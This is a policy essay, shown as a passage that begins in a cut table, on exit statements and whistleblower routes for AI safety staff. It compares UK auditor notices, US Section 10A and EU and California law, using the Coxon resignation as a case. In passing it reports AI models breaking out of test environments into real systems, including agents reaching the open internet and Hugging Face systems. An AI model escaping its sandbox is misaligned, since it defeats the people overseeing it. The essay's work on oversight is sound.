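| Other developers that draw an objection, out of 900 | 45 | 18 |
| Chance of a hidden failure after an objection | 47% | 45% |
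| Chance of a hidden failure after silence | 7% | 9% |

An objection is almost equally strong evidence of a failure in both columns. In the first column, an objection is 8 times as likely when there is a failure as when there isn't, and in the second it is 7.5 times as likely. But 85 of the 100 failures pass without comment in the second column, compared with 60 in the first. Someone who studied only the objections on a public register would miss this and could easily conclude that the register was working well.

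The damage to silence looks small for one leaver and grows with several. If five people leave the same team and none objects, the chance of a hidden failure falls to about 1% when people write freely, and only to about 5% when they are afraid. (This assumes that the five decide independently. Colleagues talk to one another and may share a lawyer, so the real figures would be less reassuring in both cases.)

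Fear could also affect the two groups differently. Someone who knows about a serious failure may have signed stricter confidentiality terms and may expect a harder fight than someone with a vague complaint. If publicity cut the first group's rate of objecting to 10% and the second group's only to 4%, an objection would raise the chance of a hidden failure to just 22%. Nobody has measured these rates for safety staff, but a legislature that introduced exit statements could learn something about them by comparing how often people object publicly and confidentially.

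### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing toward AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives".

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone. He did not accuse Anthropic of concealing a particular test result or breaking a particular promise.

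The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the first post at 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI over similar concerns had reached 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 departure from Anthropic about 1 million.

paddo credits the difference to what Coxon's colleagues did next. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making models pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and a few days later the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more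 than he disagreed. The explanation is plausible, although it's hard to separate from the timing. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

Lawmakers responded more broadly than they had to earlier warnings from staff at the two companies, according to Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, mentioned a bill on catastrophic risks that he was writing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special House session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

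The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the posts with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate behind one bill. That probably overstates their influence. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while", and Sanders was already drafting his bill, according to paddo. Even so, Coxon's posts seem to have made existing proposals more urgent and drawn in politicians who seldom spoke about AI.

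They also drew suspicion. Sceptics pointed out that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Some suggested that safety-advocacy money was behind it. By 10 September, Bolt (2026) had written in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, for the conservative outlet Townhall, that the story had become more complicated. paddo considers the press arrangement ordinary for anyone leaving with a message, and the funding claims weakly supported.

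It was fairer to criticize how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic. Critics say six weeks. The figure from paddo is four months, but paddo also dates Coxon's arrival to July 2026, which would allow ten weeks at most. Coxon had also worked on making models more capable, so he may have known less about Anthropic's safety work than someone on that team. Hubinger's reply matters more here than Coxon's motives, because Hubinger runs the relevant research and still works at Anthropic.

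Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, made a different complaint, that the post left the public anxious without telling people what to do. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, but ordinary readers can't impose one.

### What a filing would have added

An exit-statement duty limited to safety staff might not have applied to Coxon, because he worked on pretraining. To get statements like his, drafters would have to extend the duty to researchers who build the models, which would also produce many more nil statements.

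If the duty had covered Coxon, a fixed form would have settled some of the argument at once. He would have had to give his dates of employment and his role, and Anthropic could have corrected them. The form could also have required him to say whether he had raised his concerns with a manager, whether he knew of a broken safety commitment, and which of his claims came from his own work. He didn't have to address those questions on X. If he had truthfully answered that he knew of no broken commitment, readers would have learned that his objection was to the race itself.

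The company's reply is harder to judge. Anthropic's official response, as paddo recounts it, was a stock statement to CBS about its strong safeguards, while OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets. A rule modelled on the SEC's would have put Anthropic's account of the departure on file for Coxon to dispute, though that account might well have been as bland as the statement to CBS. The revealing answers came from Hubinger and others writing for themselves, and a company that had to file a formal reply might have told them to leave the matter to its lawyers.

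But colleagues do not usually come forward like that. paddo contrasts their response to Coxon with the silence after earlier resignations. A filing duty would matter most for those other leavers, whose posts reach few people and whose former employers can safely ignore them. It would produce a reply every time, though rarely one as candid as Coxon's colleagues gave.

A filing would also leave a permanent record, unlike a post, which its author can delete. Coxon created a more durable record on 5 October 2026, when he testified voluntarily before the New York City Council. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* provides a searchable transcript of the whole session, which lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified at the same hearing, so council members could question both sides. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to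 NYC council* (2026) reports that Council Speaker Julie Menin asked the companies to quantify the worst-case risk. OpenAI's representative replied that she did not know, and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable.

A register of filings would not have drawn 169 million views, and few busy legislators would have searched one. Posts and filings can work together, since the person posting could link to the filing and a reporter could check one against the other.

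### Warnings and checkable claims

Two other former researchers testified that day, both under subpoena, and their evidence is useful to compare with Coxon's. *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reports what each told the council.

| What the witness said | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| Coxon: on the current path, humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI | Nothing that a reader could inspect beforehand |
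| Coxon: most new code at the AI companies now comes from AI, and employees have stopped reviewing it very carefully | Records of code reviews, once someone has defined "carefully" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo: OpenAI took days to find out that its agents had reached the open internet during a test | System logs and internal messages |
| Alex Turner: Google signed a Pentagon contract while senior policy staff were still reviewing the 25 pages of terms and oversight measures he had proposed | Turner's document, the date of the contract and the policy staff's own account |

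Coxon's first claim is by far the most important if it is true. It may also have been the right thing to tell legislators, who decide how to regulate the whole industry. But it doesn't help a customer choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, because he accused both, or help an inspector decide where to start.

A person who believes the whole industry is reckless will probably object on leaving any developer, whether or not it is hiding something. Suppose such people object 30% of the time at developers with a hidden failure and 25% of the time at the others. An objection then raises the chance of a hidden failure only from the earlier 10% to about 12%. A claim that names a test, a date and a decision is stronger evidence because someone at a well-run company would find it much harder to make honestly.

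Checkable claims have their own weaknesses. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, well before the 2026 incident he described, so he was passing on what he had learned from others. An exit-statement form should make people separate what they saw from what they were told. Turner's account can be entirely accurate without showing that the contract was dangerous. A form that asked only for provable breaches would also exclude concerns like Coxon's, which many of his colleagues evidently shared. It would be better to have separate boxes for breaches and concerns, so that readers do not mistake a forecast for an allegation.

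The researcher in the invented case could make a checkable claim in two sentences, saying that the company's policy promised a full biological-weapons test and that her managers stopped it on a particular day before it was finished. This would reveal no prompts or colleagues' names. Readers could compare the claim with the published policy but could not see the test records, so if the company denied it, they would have only her word against the company's. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported before the hearing that Menin had invited current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". The researcher could safely share the test records only confidentially.

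## How a confidential notice to a regulator works

When an auditor resigns from a British bank, it has to write one account of the departure for a regulator, which must keep it secret, and another for shareholders and a public register. A rule for AI could divide a safety researcher's statement the same way, putting her test records in the confidential account and her two-sentence claim in the public one.

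### What the auditor tells the regulator

Section 344 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 is the closest existing model for an exit statement that only a regulator reads. An auditor or actuary who resigns before their term ends, is removed by the firm or is not reappointed must tell the regulator "without delay". They must also report anything connected with their departure that they think deserves the regulator's attention, or state that there is nothing to report. Notices about banks and insurers go to the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England. Most others go to the Financial Conduct Authority.

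The section is very short. It doesn't define a disagreement or a reportable event, as the SEC does, and it doesn't require the auditor to say why it left. An auditor that resigned because the fee was too low could write that it had nothing to report. A duty this loose would produce a poor public register, but a regulator can phone the auditor and ask what it meant.

The FCA's rulebook repeats the duty in *SUP 3.8 Rights and duties of auditors*, but applies it earlier. The auditor must write once it has been formally told that it will lose the job, even if it is still in post. Writing early would help safety staff too, because a researcher working her notice period can still check her dates against the test logs.

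The same chapter explains that an auditor breaches no duty by giving the regulator information in good faith, if it reasonably believes the information is relevant to the regulator's work. This protection continues after the appointment ends, whereas California's SB 53 does not mention former staff. The duty to attend meetings and answer the regulator's requests may lapse when the auditor leaves, because it falls on "an auditor of a firm". An AI rule should specify how long former staff must remain available to answer follow-up questions.

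The FCA can disqualify an auditor who fails to give it required information, or publish a statement about the failure, under a provision that Better Regulation reproduces. A regulator couldn't disqualify a safety researcher in the same way, because she doesn't need a licence to work. Fining her for not submitting a form seems harsh, particularly if she kept quiet out of fear, so a legislature might do better to penalise developers that don't give departing staff the form and the time to complete it.

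### What the nil statement achieves

Because the nil statement is compulsory, a departing employee who sends nothing is in breach, and the regulator can follow up. Suppose a developer's records show that 20 safety staff left in a year and 19 sent statements. The regulator can then contact the one who didn't. If statements were voluntary and only two people sent them, the regulator would know nothing about the other 18.

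Requiring a nil statement from departing staff who have no concerns also protects those who do. An employer that discovers a former employee has written to a regulator voluntarily can guess why. If everyone has to write, the employer learns nothing from knowing that she did. This works only if the employer can't read the statements, so a public register can't provide the same protection.

Signing a false nil statement is risky because the regulator can re-examine it after a scandal. The risk for an auditor is smaller than it looks, though, because section 344 covers what the auditor *thinks* the regulator should know, and an auditor can always reply that it honestly thought the matter too minor. An AI form could make that defence harder to use by including factual questions whose answers are much easier to check, such as whether anyone stopped a safety test that the company had promised to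 finish.

### The public statement about the same departure

Section 519 of the *Companies Act 2006* governs the auditor's public account. An auditor leaving a "public interest company" (broadly a bank, an insurer or a company listed on a UK regulated market) must always state its reasons. It must also describe any connected matters that it thinks shareholders or creditors need to know.

The public therefore has to receive a reason, which section 344 does not require. But if there is nothing else to report, the auditor of a public interest company has to say so only to the regulator.

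Publication is slow, and the company has a chance to object. If an auditor resigns from a bank on 1 June, the timetable is as follows:

- **On 1 June** the auditor sends the statement to the bank with its resignation, and a copy to the body that oversees its audit work.
- **By 15 June** the bank must send the statement to everyone entitled to its accounts, or ask a court to stop it.
- **By 28 June** the auditor must send it to Companies House, the public register of companies, unless it learned by 21 June that the bank had gone to court.

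The court can excuse the bank from circulating the statement only if the auditor is using it "to secure needless publicity for defamatory matter", and can order the auditor to pay some or all of the costs. Few auditors' statements will meet that test, but a similar clause in an AI rule would let a developer with good lawyers delay an unwelcome statement until after a launch.

Within 28 days, the bank must also either send the oversight body its own account of why the auditor left or endorse the auditor's version. The oversight body can then compare the two.

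The official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* explain that the previous law, from 1985, required departing auditors to make a statement only if they saw something relevant to report. The 2006 Act required one from every departing auditor, even if only to declare that there was nothing to report. In 2015 Parliament exempted many auditors of less prominent companies who leave at the normal time or for a routine reason. If those auditors still file a nil statement, it doesn't go to Companies House. Someone who finds no statement on the register for such a company can't tell whether the auditor had no concerns or failed to file.

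ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, has seen more auditors' statements reach Companies House late or not at all (*Auditor resignations*, 2026). Companies House had rejected some for formal errors, and the auditors never resubmitted them. Some of the statements ICAEW received gave reasons too generic to be useful.

ICAEW's *Driving more informative auditor resignation statements* (2022) recounts that Sir Donald Brydon's review of British auditing concluded that the vast majority of auditors' resignation statements contained little of substance. Brydon wanted departing auditors to answer set questions, including whether the company had withheld information and whether trust between auditor and management had broken down. ICAEW worried that auditors would need legal advice before answering, which would cause delay. The government thought auditors might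 write so little because they feared being sued, but auditors told ICAEW that this was not the reason.

If an auditor suspects money laundering, a frank public statement might "tip off" the people involved, which can be an offence. A confidential notice to the authorities avoids this problem.

The notices under section 344 are probably fuller than the public ones, but nobody outside the regulators can compare the two, because the section 344 notices are secret by law.

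### When a firm reports a manager's departure

British financial firms also have to notify the FCA when a senior manager it has approved leaves. They do this on Form C, where they give the reason for the departure and anything that might affect the person's fitness for another such job. The public Financial Services Register shows which approved roles the person held and when, but not why they left. The FCA has the firm's explanation, though not necessarily the manager's, because the manager doesn't have to file one.

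The division between public dates and confidential reasons would be easy to apply to heads of safety at AI developers. In Burks and Stevens' study of auditor dismissals, timing predicted later trouble better than the disclosed reasons did, so a list of dates alone could still be useful. A public list of every junior researcher who leaves would be harder to justify.

### Where the regulator may send it

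Once a notice reaches the FCA or the PRA, section 348 of the 2000 Act restricts disclosure of the confidential information in it. The 2018 text, *Restrictions on disclosure of confidential information by FCA, PRA etc*, defines "confidential information" as information about any person's business or other affairs that the regulator received in doing its job. The definition excludes anything already lawfully public, and summaries that reveal nothing about any particular person.

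Under section 348, the regulator may not disclose confidential information without the consent of the person who supplied it and, if different, the person it concerns. For an auditor's notice, both the auditor and the bank must normally consent. If an AI rule copied section 348, the researcher's consent would not be enough to release her statement. The developer would also have to agree, and so, probably, would the two colleagues she named. A drafter who wants to allow later publication should not give the developer that veto.

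The duty of secrecy also binds former employees of the regulator, outside experts it instructs, and anyone who obtains the information from them. This part is well worth copying, because a regulator without enough technical staff could show the researcher's prompts to an outside specialist, and an official who later took a job at a rival developer would still be bound. When the FCA refused a request for information in 2026, it explained that disclosure in breach of section 348 would be a criminal offence.

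Section 348 doesn't stop the auditor from repeating what it knew before writing the notice, although its contract or professional duties might. Under the 2020 text of section 349 (Better Regulation, 2020), Treasury regulations can let the regulator pass information to other bodies for their public functions, to people involved in legal proceedings, and to ministers for any purpose. Anyone who tells a departing staff member that her statement is "confidential" should also tell her which officials may read it.

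### The US version

The United States also has a confidential route for auditors, alongside the public letters filed with the SEC. This route, Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, covers illegal acts and applies whether or not the auditor leaves. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by the audit office of Congress, describes how a concern is passed up.

1. An auditor that finds a possible illegal act tells the appropriate managers as soon as it can, and makes sure that the board or its audit committee knows.
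2. The auditor reports formally to the board if it concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that senior managers have not put it right, and that their failure will probably make the auditor resign or depart from its standard report.
3. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send the SEC its own report.

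A board that received the report on a Monday would therefore have until Tuesday, and the auditor until Wednesday. The auditor may resign at the last stage but must still send the report by the same deadline (OpenJurist, *15 USC 78j1*). Otherwise an auditor could avoid the duty by resigning. The statute also protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they write in these reports.

The company's notice must name the auditor and either summarise or attach the auditor's report. Under the SEC's Rule 10A-1, as reproduced by FindLaw, the company may add its own views. The SEC treats the notice as an investigative record, exempt from freedom of information requests for as long as the SEC's other investigative records are. The company must still make any required public filings, including a Form 8-K if the auditor resigns.

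The confidential report and the public notice each act as a check on the other. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*, a 2025 document justifying the rule, argues that companies and auditors are unlikely to publish anything that contradicts what they have told the SEC in private. GAO also found that SEC staff read the public notices of auditor changes for signs that someone should have sent a confidential report.

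### Why so few reports arrive

According to GAO, the SEC received six Section 10A reports from the scheme's start in 1996 to December 1999, and another 23 by May 2003. In fiscal 2002 it received about 2,800 public filings on auditor changes, although the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen made that an unusual year. The SEC's 2025 document gives an average of about five Section 10A reports a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 altogether. That average is below the threshold of ten a year at which the reports would count as a "collection of information" under US paperwork law.

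Accountants' representatives told GAO that companies usually fix the problem once the auditor raises it. The SEC similarly describes the duty as "additional leverage" for auditors over managers. If that is right, a low number of reports is partly a sign of success, because the threat of a report was enough to make companies fix the problem.

John Dingell, the congressman who had asked for the review, was not persuaded. "The numbers are abysmal," he wrote in a letter that the Committee on Energy and Commerce Democrats (2003) published. Some evidence supported his view. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven cases against auditors for allegedly failing to report, a large number compared with the 29 reports received.

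A concern can also stop at many points before it reaches the regulator, because a report is required only after certain conditions are met. Howard Scheck, then chief accountant in the SEC's enforcement division, pointed out that "a series of things need to occur" before an auditor has to write to the SEC. In *Remarks before the 2011 AICPA National Conference* (Scheck, 2011), he worried about companies that investigate themselves with in-house lawyers, and about audit teams that handle an allegation without telling their firm's head office.

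A safety researcher would face similar obstacles under a law modeled on Section 10A. She would have to show that her managers had broken a law, that the breach was serious, and that they had had a fair chance to correct it. She might be unable to show that shortening the biological-weapons test broke a law, since breaking a voluntary safety policy isn't always illegal.

### Choices for an AI rule

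| Notice | Who writes it | Must they write if nothing is wrong? | Does the company see it? | Who else can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK auditor's notice (section 344) | The auditor | Yes | The law doesn't require it | The PRA or FCA, and bodies they may lawfully share it with |
| UK auditor's statement (section 519) | The auditor | Always at public interest companies, sometimes at others | Yes, before the public | Shareholders, then usually anyone |
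| UK notice of a manager's departure | The firm | Yes | The firm wrote it | The FCA; the public sees roles and dates |
| US notice of an illegal act (Section 10A) | The company, or the auditor if the company fails to | No | Yes, before the SEC | The SEC, and other law enforcement agencies where appropriate |

Section 344 is the better starting point for safety staff, mainly because it has no threshold. There are few frontier developers, so a regulator could handle a statement from every departing employee, and most would probably have nothing to report. The US design makes sense for an authority that oversees thousands of listed companies and wants to hear only about the worst cases.

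Whether the developer should see the text is a harder choice. Section 10A gives managers a strong reason to fix a problem, because they can avoid a report to the SEC by fixing it first. Similarly, a developer that knew what the researcher was about to write might finish the test. But the researcher would have to show her accusation to the people who will write her references, and she would probably soften it.

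Even if the developer doesn't see the departing employee's statement, the regulator still has to hear the developer's side before acting. To avoid identifying her, the regulator could ask for the records of every biological-weapons test in the past six months, rather than just the one she complained about. This would take longer, and in a small team her managers might still guess who complained.

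A drafter also has to decide how much to ask departing staff. Section 344's single open question suits auditors, who know what a regulator cares about. Safety staff have no such shared training, so a form with questions like Brydon's, followed by an open one, would probably get more information from them. Questions that would lead an auditor to consult a lawyer before a public filing are easier to answer in confidence, though a cautious departing employee might still want advice.

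### Candour, speed and panic

Defenders of confidential notices argue that people write more freely when the public can't read what they write. The poor quality of British resignation statements fits that argument. But auditors send very few Section 10A reports, even though these have always been secret, so secrecy alone does not produce candour.

The argument about speed has better support. According to the SEC's 2025 document, Congress wanted the SEC to hear about illegal acts before companies had prepared their "more deliberately crafted public disclosures". A notice that nobody has to polish for investors can go out in a day, but Super Micro's investors waited about three months for a public filing about EY's concerns. A researcher who has only a week before a launch therefore needs the confidential notice, because a public filing could come too late.

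Fear of panic is a good reason for secrecy in banking. Depositors who read that an auditor doubts their bank may withdraw their money, and the bank can then fail over a problem the regulator might have fixed. AI has no close equivalent, since customers who stop using a model don't make it more dangerous. Alarm might reduce a developer's sales, but that is a weak reason to keep its customers uninformed. The better reason for secrecy in AI is that some statements contain instructions for getting around safeguards.

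The main objection to a confidential notice is that outsiders, and often the person who wrote it, cannot tell whether the regulator did anything. In 2023, the FCA found that some whistleblowers felt it had not listened to them and was reluctant to act. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Therese Chambers, one of the FCA's enforcement directors, told them that confidentiality law often restricted what it could share. The FCA has since promised fuller closing letters, and it publishes totals of reports received and action taken, but a whistleblower may still not learn from either what happened to the firm they reported.

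The FCA proposed to name more of the firms it was investigating, partly to give whistleblowers confidence, but softened the plan after a backlash from the industry (Beale, *Whistleblower's rights under watered down FCA's name and shame plans*).

The US scheme is just as opaque. In two months of 2011, more than 24 companies based mainly in China filed public notices of auditor resignations, accounting irregularities or both. Some of the auditors' letters mentioned possible illegal acts of the kind Section 10A covers. Francine McKenna (2012), who writes about the audit industry, tried to find out whether those auditors had also warned the SEC in confidence. She asked the SEC for copies of all such reports since 2007 and the number in each year, and it withheld both. Withholding the yearly number is hard to defend, because publishing it would have exposed no company or auditor.

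An independent reviewer who reads the regulator's files can answer part of the objection without publishing anything. In February 2026 the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner (2026), who reviews complaints about the FCA, read its files on one whistleblower's reports and asked it further questions. In a different case the next month, the Commissioner agreed that section 348 prevented the FCA from telling a whistleblower what action it had taken, if any, but could confirm from the file that the FCA had reviewed the concerns appropriately. This confirmation is much better than the regulator's word alone, though most whistleblowers want more.

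GAO did a similar check for Section 10A, counting the reports and asking what had become of each one. It did so at Dingell's request, and when McKenna checked in June 2011, it had not repeated the exercise since 2003. That gap covered the whole financial crisis. An AI statute could require an outside body to read a sample of exit statements every year and report whether the regulator had followed them up, so that the check would not depend on a legislator's interest.

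## When a report may go from the regulator to the public

Under EU whistleblower law, if a regulator fails to act on a confidential report within a set time, the person who wrote it can make the same information public, and the law forbids their former employer to punish them for it. They need nobody's consent, whereas a British regulator bound by section 348 would normally need both theirs and the company's before publishing the information.

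### Three tiers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. Under the directive, a person can report inside the company, make an external report to a competent authority, or make a public disclosure, which means putting the information in the public domain.

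People do not have to report to the company first. Article 10 of the directive allows them to go to an authority after reporting to the company or "by directly reporting through external reporting channels". Member states must encourage people to report to the company first, but only if it can deal with the problem effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the directive for people working in AI, add that someone can use both channels at once.

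Direct access to an authority is especially useful to people who have left, because companies must open their internal channels to current workers but can choose whether to let former staff use them. A researcher who wants her employer's answer should therefore report before her last day. The directive also protects former workers who report what they learned in the job, and no contract can waive that protection.

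The directive protects former workers who report information "acquired in a work-based relationship which has since ended", so it may not cover what they hear after leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, testified about an incident at OpenAI that happened after he had left. A colleague who was there at the time would have a stronger claim to protection than he would.

### One report, with dates

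A company or authority that receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days. A company then has up to three months to tell the person who made the report what it has done or plans to do, and why. An authority also has three months, or six "in duly justified cases", and must later tell the person the final outcome of any investigation.

Suppose the researcher in the invented case works for a developer in Paris, and on Monday 1 March 2027 she reports that her managers cut short the biological-weapons test. The launch is on 8 March. The directive does not set a start date for an authority's three months, so in the table they run from the acknowledgement, as they do under the rule for companies.

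| Step | She tells the company first | She goes straight to the authority |
|---|---|---|
| She reports to the company | 1 March | – |
| The company acknowledges by | 8 March | – |
| The company gives feedback by | 8 June | – |
| She reports to the authority | 9 June | 1 March |
| The authority acknowledges by | 16 June | 8 March |
| The authority gives feedback by | 16 September | 8 June |
| In a justified case, it gives feedback by | 16 December | 8 September |

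If she waits for the company's answer first, more than nine months can pass before the authority's deadline expires. If she goes straight to the authority, the wait can be a little over three months, or six in a justified case. Either way, customers will have been using the model since 8 March, and the developer may have replaced it before she can tell them about the test.

An exit-statement law could save some of this time by treating the statement itself as an external report. The authority's deadline would then start on the day a departing employee filed the statement, unless the statement raised no concerns. The employee wouldn't have to decide separately to become a whistleblower.

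### When the law protects going public

Article 15 protects a public disclosure if the person meets any one of these conditions:

1. They reported to an authority, directly or after trying the company, and there was no appropriate action by the deadline.
2. They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
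3. They have reasonable grounds to believe that an external report would expose them to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively. Someone might destroy the evidence, for example, or the authority might be colluding with the company.

Koivula and Koch describe the first condition as having reported internally or externally, which is looser than the directive's wording. A researcher who told only her managers and heard nothing for three months would not meet the directive's condition. She would have to report to an authority and wait again, or rely on one of the other two conditions.

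She also needs reasonable grounds to believe that her report is true. She keeps the protection if she makes an honest mistake, but member states must penalise people who knowingly report something false. Her confidentiality terms don't bind her if she reasonably believes that the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. She could tell a newspaper that her managers stopped the test, but she would struggle to argue that she also needed to publish the prompts.

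Some countries have separate laws protecting people who speak directly to the press. Article 15 doesn't override those laws, so a departing employee in one of these countries may be free to speak sooner.

### What the AI Act adds

The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, and AI was not originally one of them. Article 87 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces, applies the directive to reports of infringements of the Act. According to eucrim, this protection was due to begin on 2 August 2026. Until then, someone reporting an AI problem was protected only if the problem also fell under an area already covered, such as product safety or privacy.

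The AI Office opened its reporting tool in November 2025, more than eight months before that date. People can use the tool if they have a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the Office supervises. That includes employees, contractors, shareholders and board members. Members of the public can use a separate complaints form, but they have to identify themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page.

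Whistleblowers can write to the EU AI Office in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out their names. According to the European Commission, a secure inbox then lets the Office ask follow-up questions without learning who they are. Investigators can therefore ask about anything they don't understand, which they often can't do with anonymous reports.

AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) reports that three designated staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The Office also volunteered to meet the confidentiality standards the directive sets for national authorities. AIWI, which gave limited advice on the tool's policies, said it could not check how well these protections worked in practice.

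The Office allows itself seven working days to confirm receipt and 14 to tell the person whether it can handle the case. If the researcher wrote on 1 March, she might have to wait until 10 March for a confirmation and until 19 March to learn whether the Office could handle her case. The launch would take place on 8 March, before either deadline.

An exit-statement law could not rely on this tool alone, because the Office has no way to match an anonymous report to a list of departing employees. The tool would still be useful alongside such a law, because an employee who filed a cautious statement under her own name could add what she left out anonymously.

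People outside the EU can use the tool too, but AIWI says that protection from retaliation depends on having an employment contract under EU law. A researcher in San Francisco could report to the AI Office and have no EU protection if her employer found out. California's SB 53 doesn't name foreign authorities among its protected recipients either. She might qualify for SEC whistleblower protection if her information showed that the company had misled its shareholders, but she would have to follow a separate procedure and would probably need a lawyer. Many safety staff are in her position because several of the largest frontier developers are American.

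### Amendments and gaps in national law

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the changes, is dated 30 July, three days before the whistleblower protection was due to begin. Most guidance for whistleblowers predates the amendments, so anyone relying on Article 87 should read it in the amended Act.

National law is probably the bigger problem. A whistleblower who loses her job sues in a national court, under the law her country passed to implement the directive. All member states had such a law by July 2025. But the Commission had found in 2024 that several states needed to improve what people could report and how well the law protected whistleblowers, according to Koivula and Koch. The rules on public disclosure also varied, and many countries allowed it only as a last resort.

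Koivula and Koch wrote before August 2026, when member states had not yet added the AI Act to these laws, and warned that some might be late. In Ireland, where several US technology companies have their European headquarters, the government had not designated a specialist recipient for AI concerns, though people could take them to a general commissioner. Countries may have closed some of these gaps since, so a departing employee should check her country's current law.

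Whether she should write to Brussels or to a national authority is also debatable. The directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report externally in their own country. Koivula and Koch nevertheless expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, and noted that they could refer cases to EU bodies. Their advice predates the AI Office's tool, but someone who expects a legal fight might still want to report to both.

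### Dangers that break no rule

The directive protects reports of "breaches", which include both illegal acts and acts that obey the letter of a rule but defeat its purpose. People can also report reasonable suspicions, attempts to conceal breaches, and breaches that are very likely to happen. A breach still requires a rule, and whether one exists depends on the kind of AI concern.

**The shortened test** probably qualifies. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer could argue that its other tests were enough, but the researcher needs only reasonable grounds for thinking otherwise.

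**A danger inside the company** is a harder case. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a developer's internal use of a model. This gap is serious because the models that broke out of test environments in 2026 did so while their developers were still testing them.

**An objection to the whole industry** almost certainly doesn't qualify for the directive's protection. Jacob Coxon objected to a race toward AI that can improve itself, and no rule forbids that race. Posting an opinion needs less protection than publishing a secret, but someone who supported the same opinion with internal documents could not rely on the directive.

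The AI Office accepts a wider range of reports than the directive protects. AIWI quotes the Office's invitation to report "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists "harmful practices" as well as suspected infringements. But a person who reports a danger that breaks no rule may be protected only by the Office's promise of confidentiality.

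Many exit statements would contain that kind of worry. An exit-statement law therefore needs its own ban on retaliation, covering anything a departing employee honestly writes on the form, whether or not it describes a breach.

### In California, the authorities are the last stop

SB 53 gives safety staff and other employees different rights. The table follows the description by the Institute for Law & AI.

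| | Safety staff, under SB 53 | Any employee, under California's general law |
|---|---|---|
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A violation of any law, including SB 53 |
| Whom they can tell inside the company | A manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | A manager with authority over them, or an employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
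| Whom they can tell outside it | The Attorney General or a federal authority | A government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry |
| Whether they can tell the press or the public | Not on the list | Not on the list |

Safety staff are employees too, so they can use either column. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, so if the developer promised the full test in that framework, it broke the law by cutting the test short. The researcher can report that violation without having to meet the threshold for a catastrophic risk. A colleague outside the safety team could report it too.

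SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly briefings to the board. But if the updates are empty and the Attorney General does nothing, the researcher gains no right to go public. The closest thing to a public tier is testimony at a hearing, which a public body may hold in open session.

People who test models for outside organisations have even fewer rights. Ganz and Koch complain in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that lawmakers cut protection for these evaluators from the bill at the last minute. A non-disclosure agreement can therefore stop an evaluator from warning a regulator or the public, even if mass harm is imminent.

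New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers contractors and protects reports of a danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. The state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, is a separate statute.

### What Congress has proposed

Federal law gives most private-sector employees no general right to report a danger. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and warned the government.

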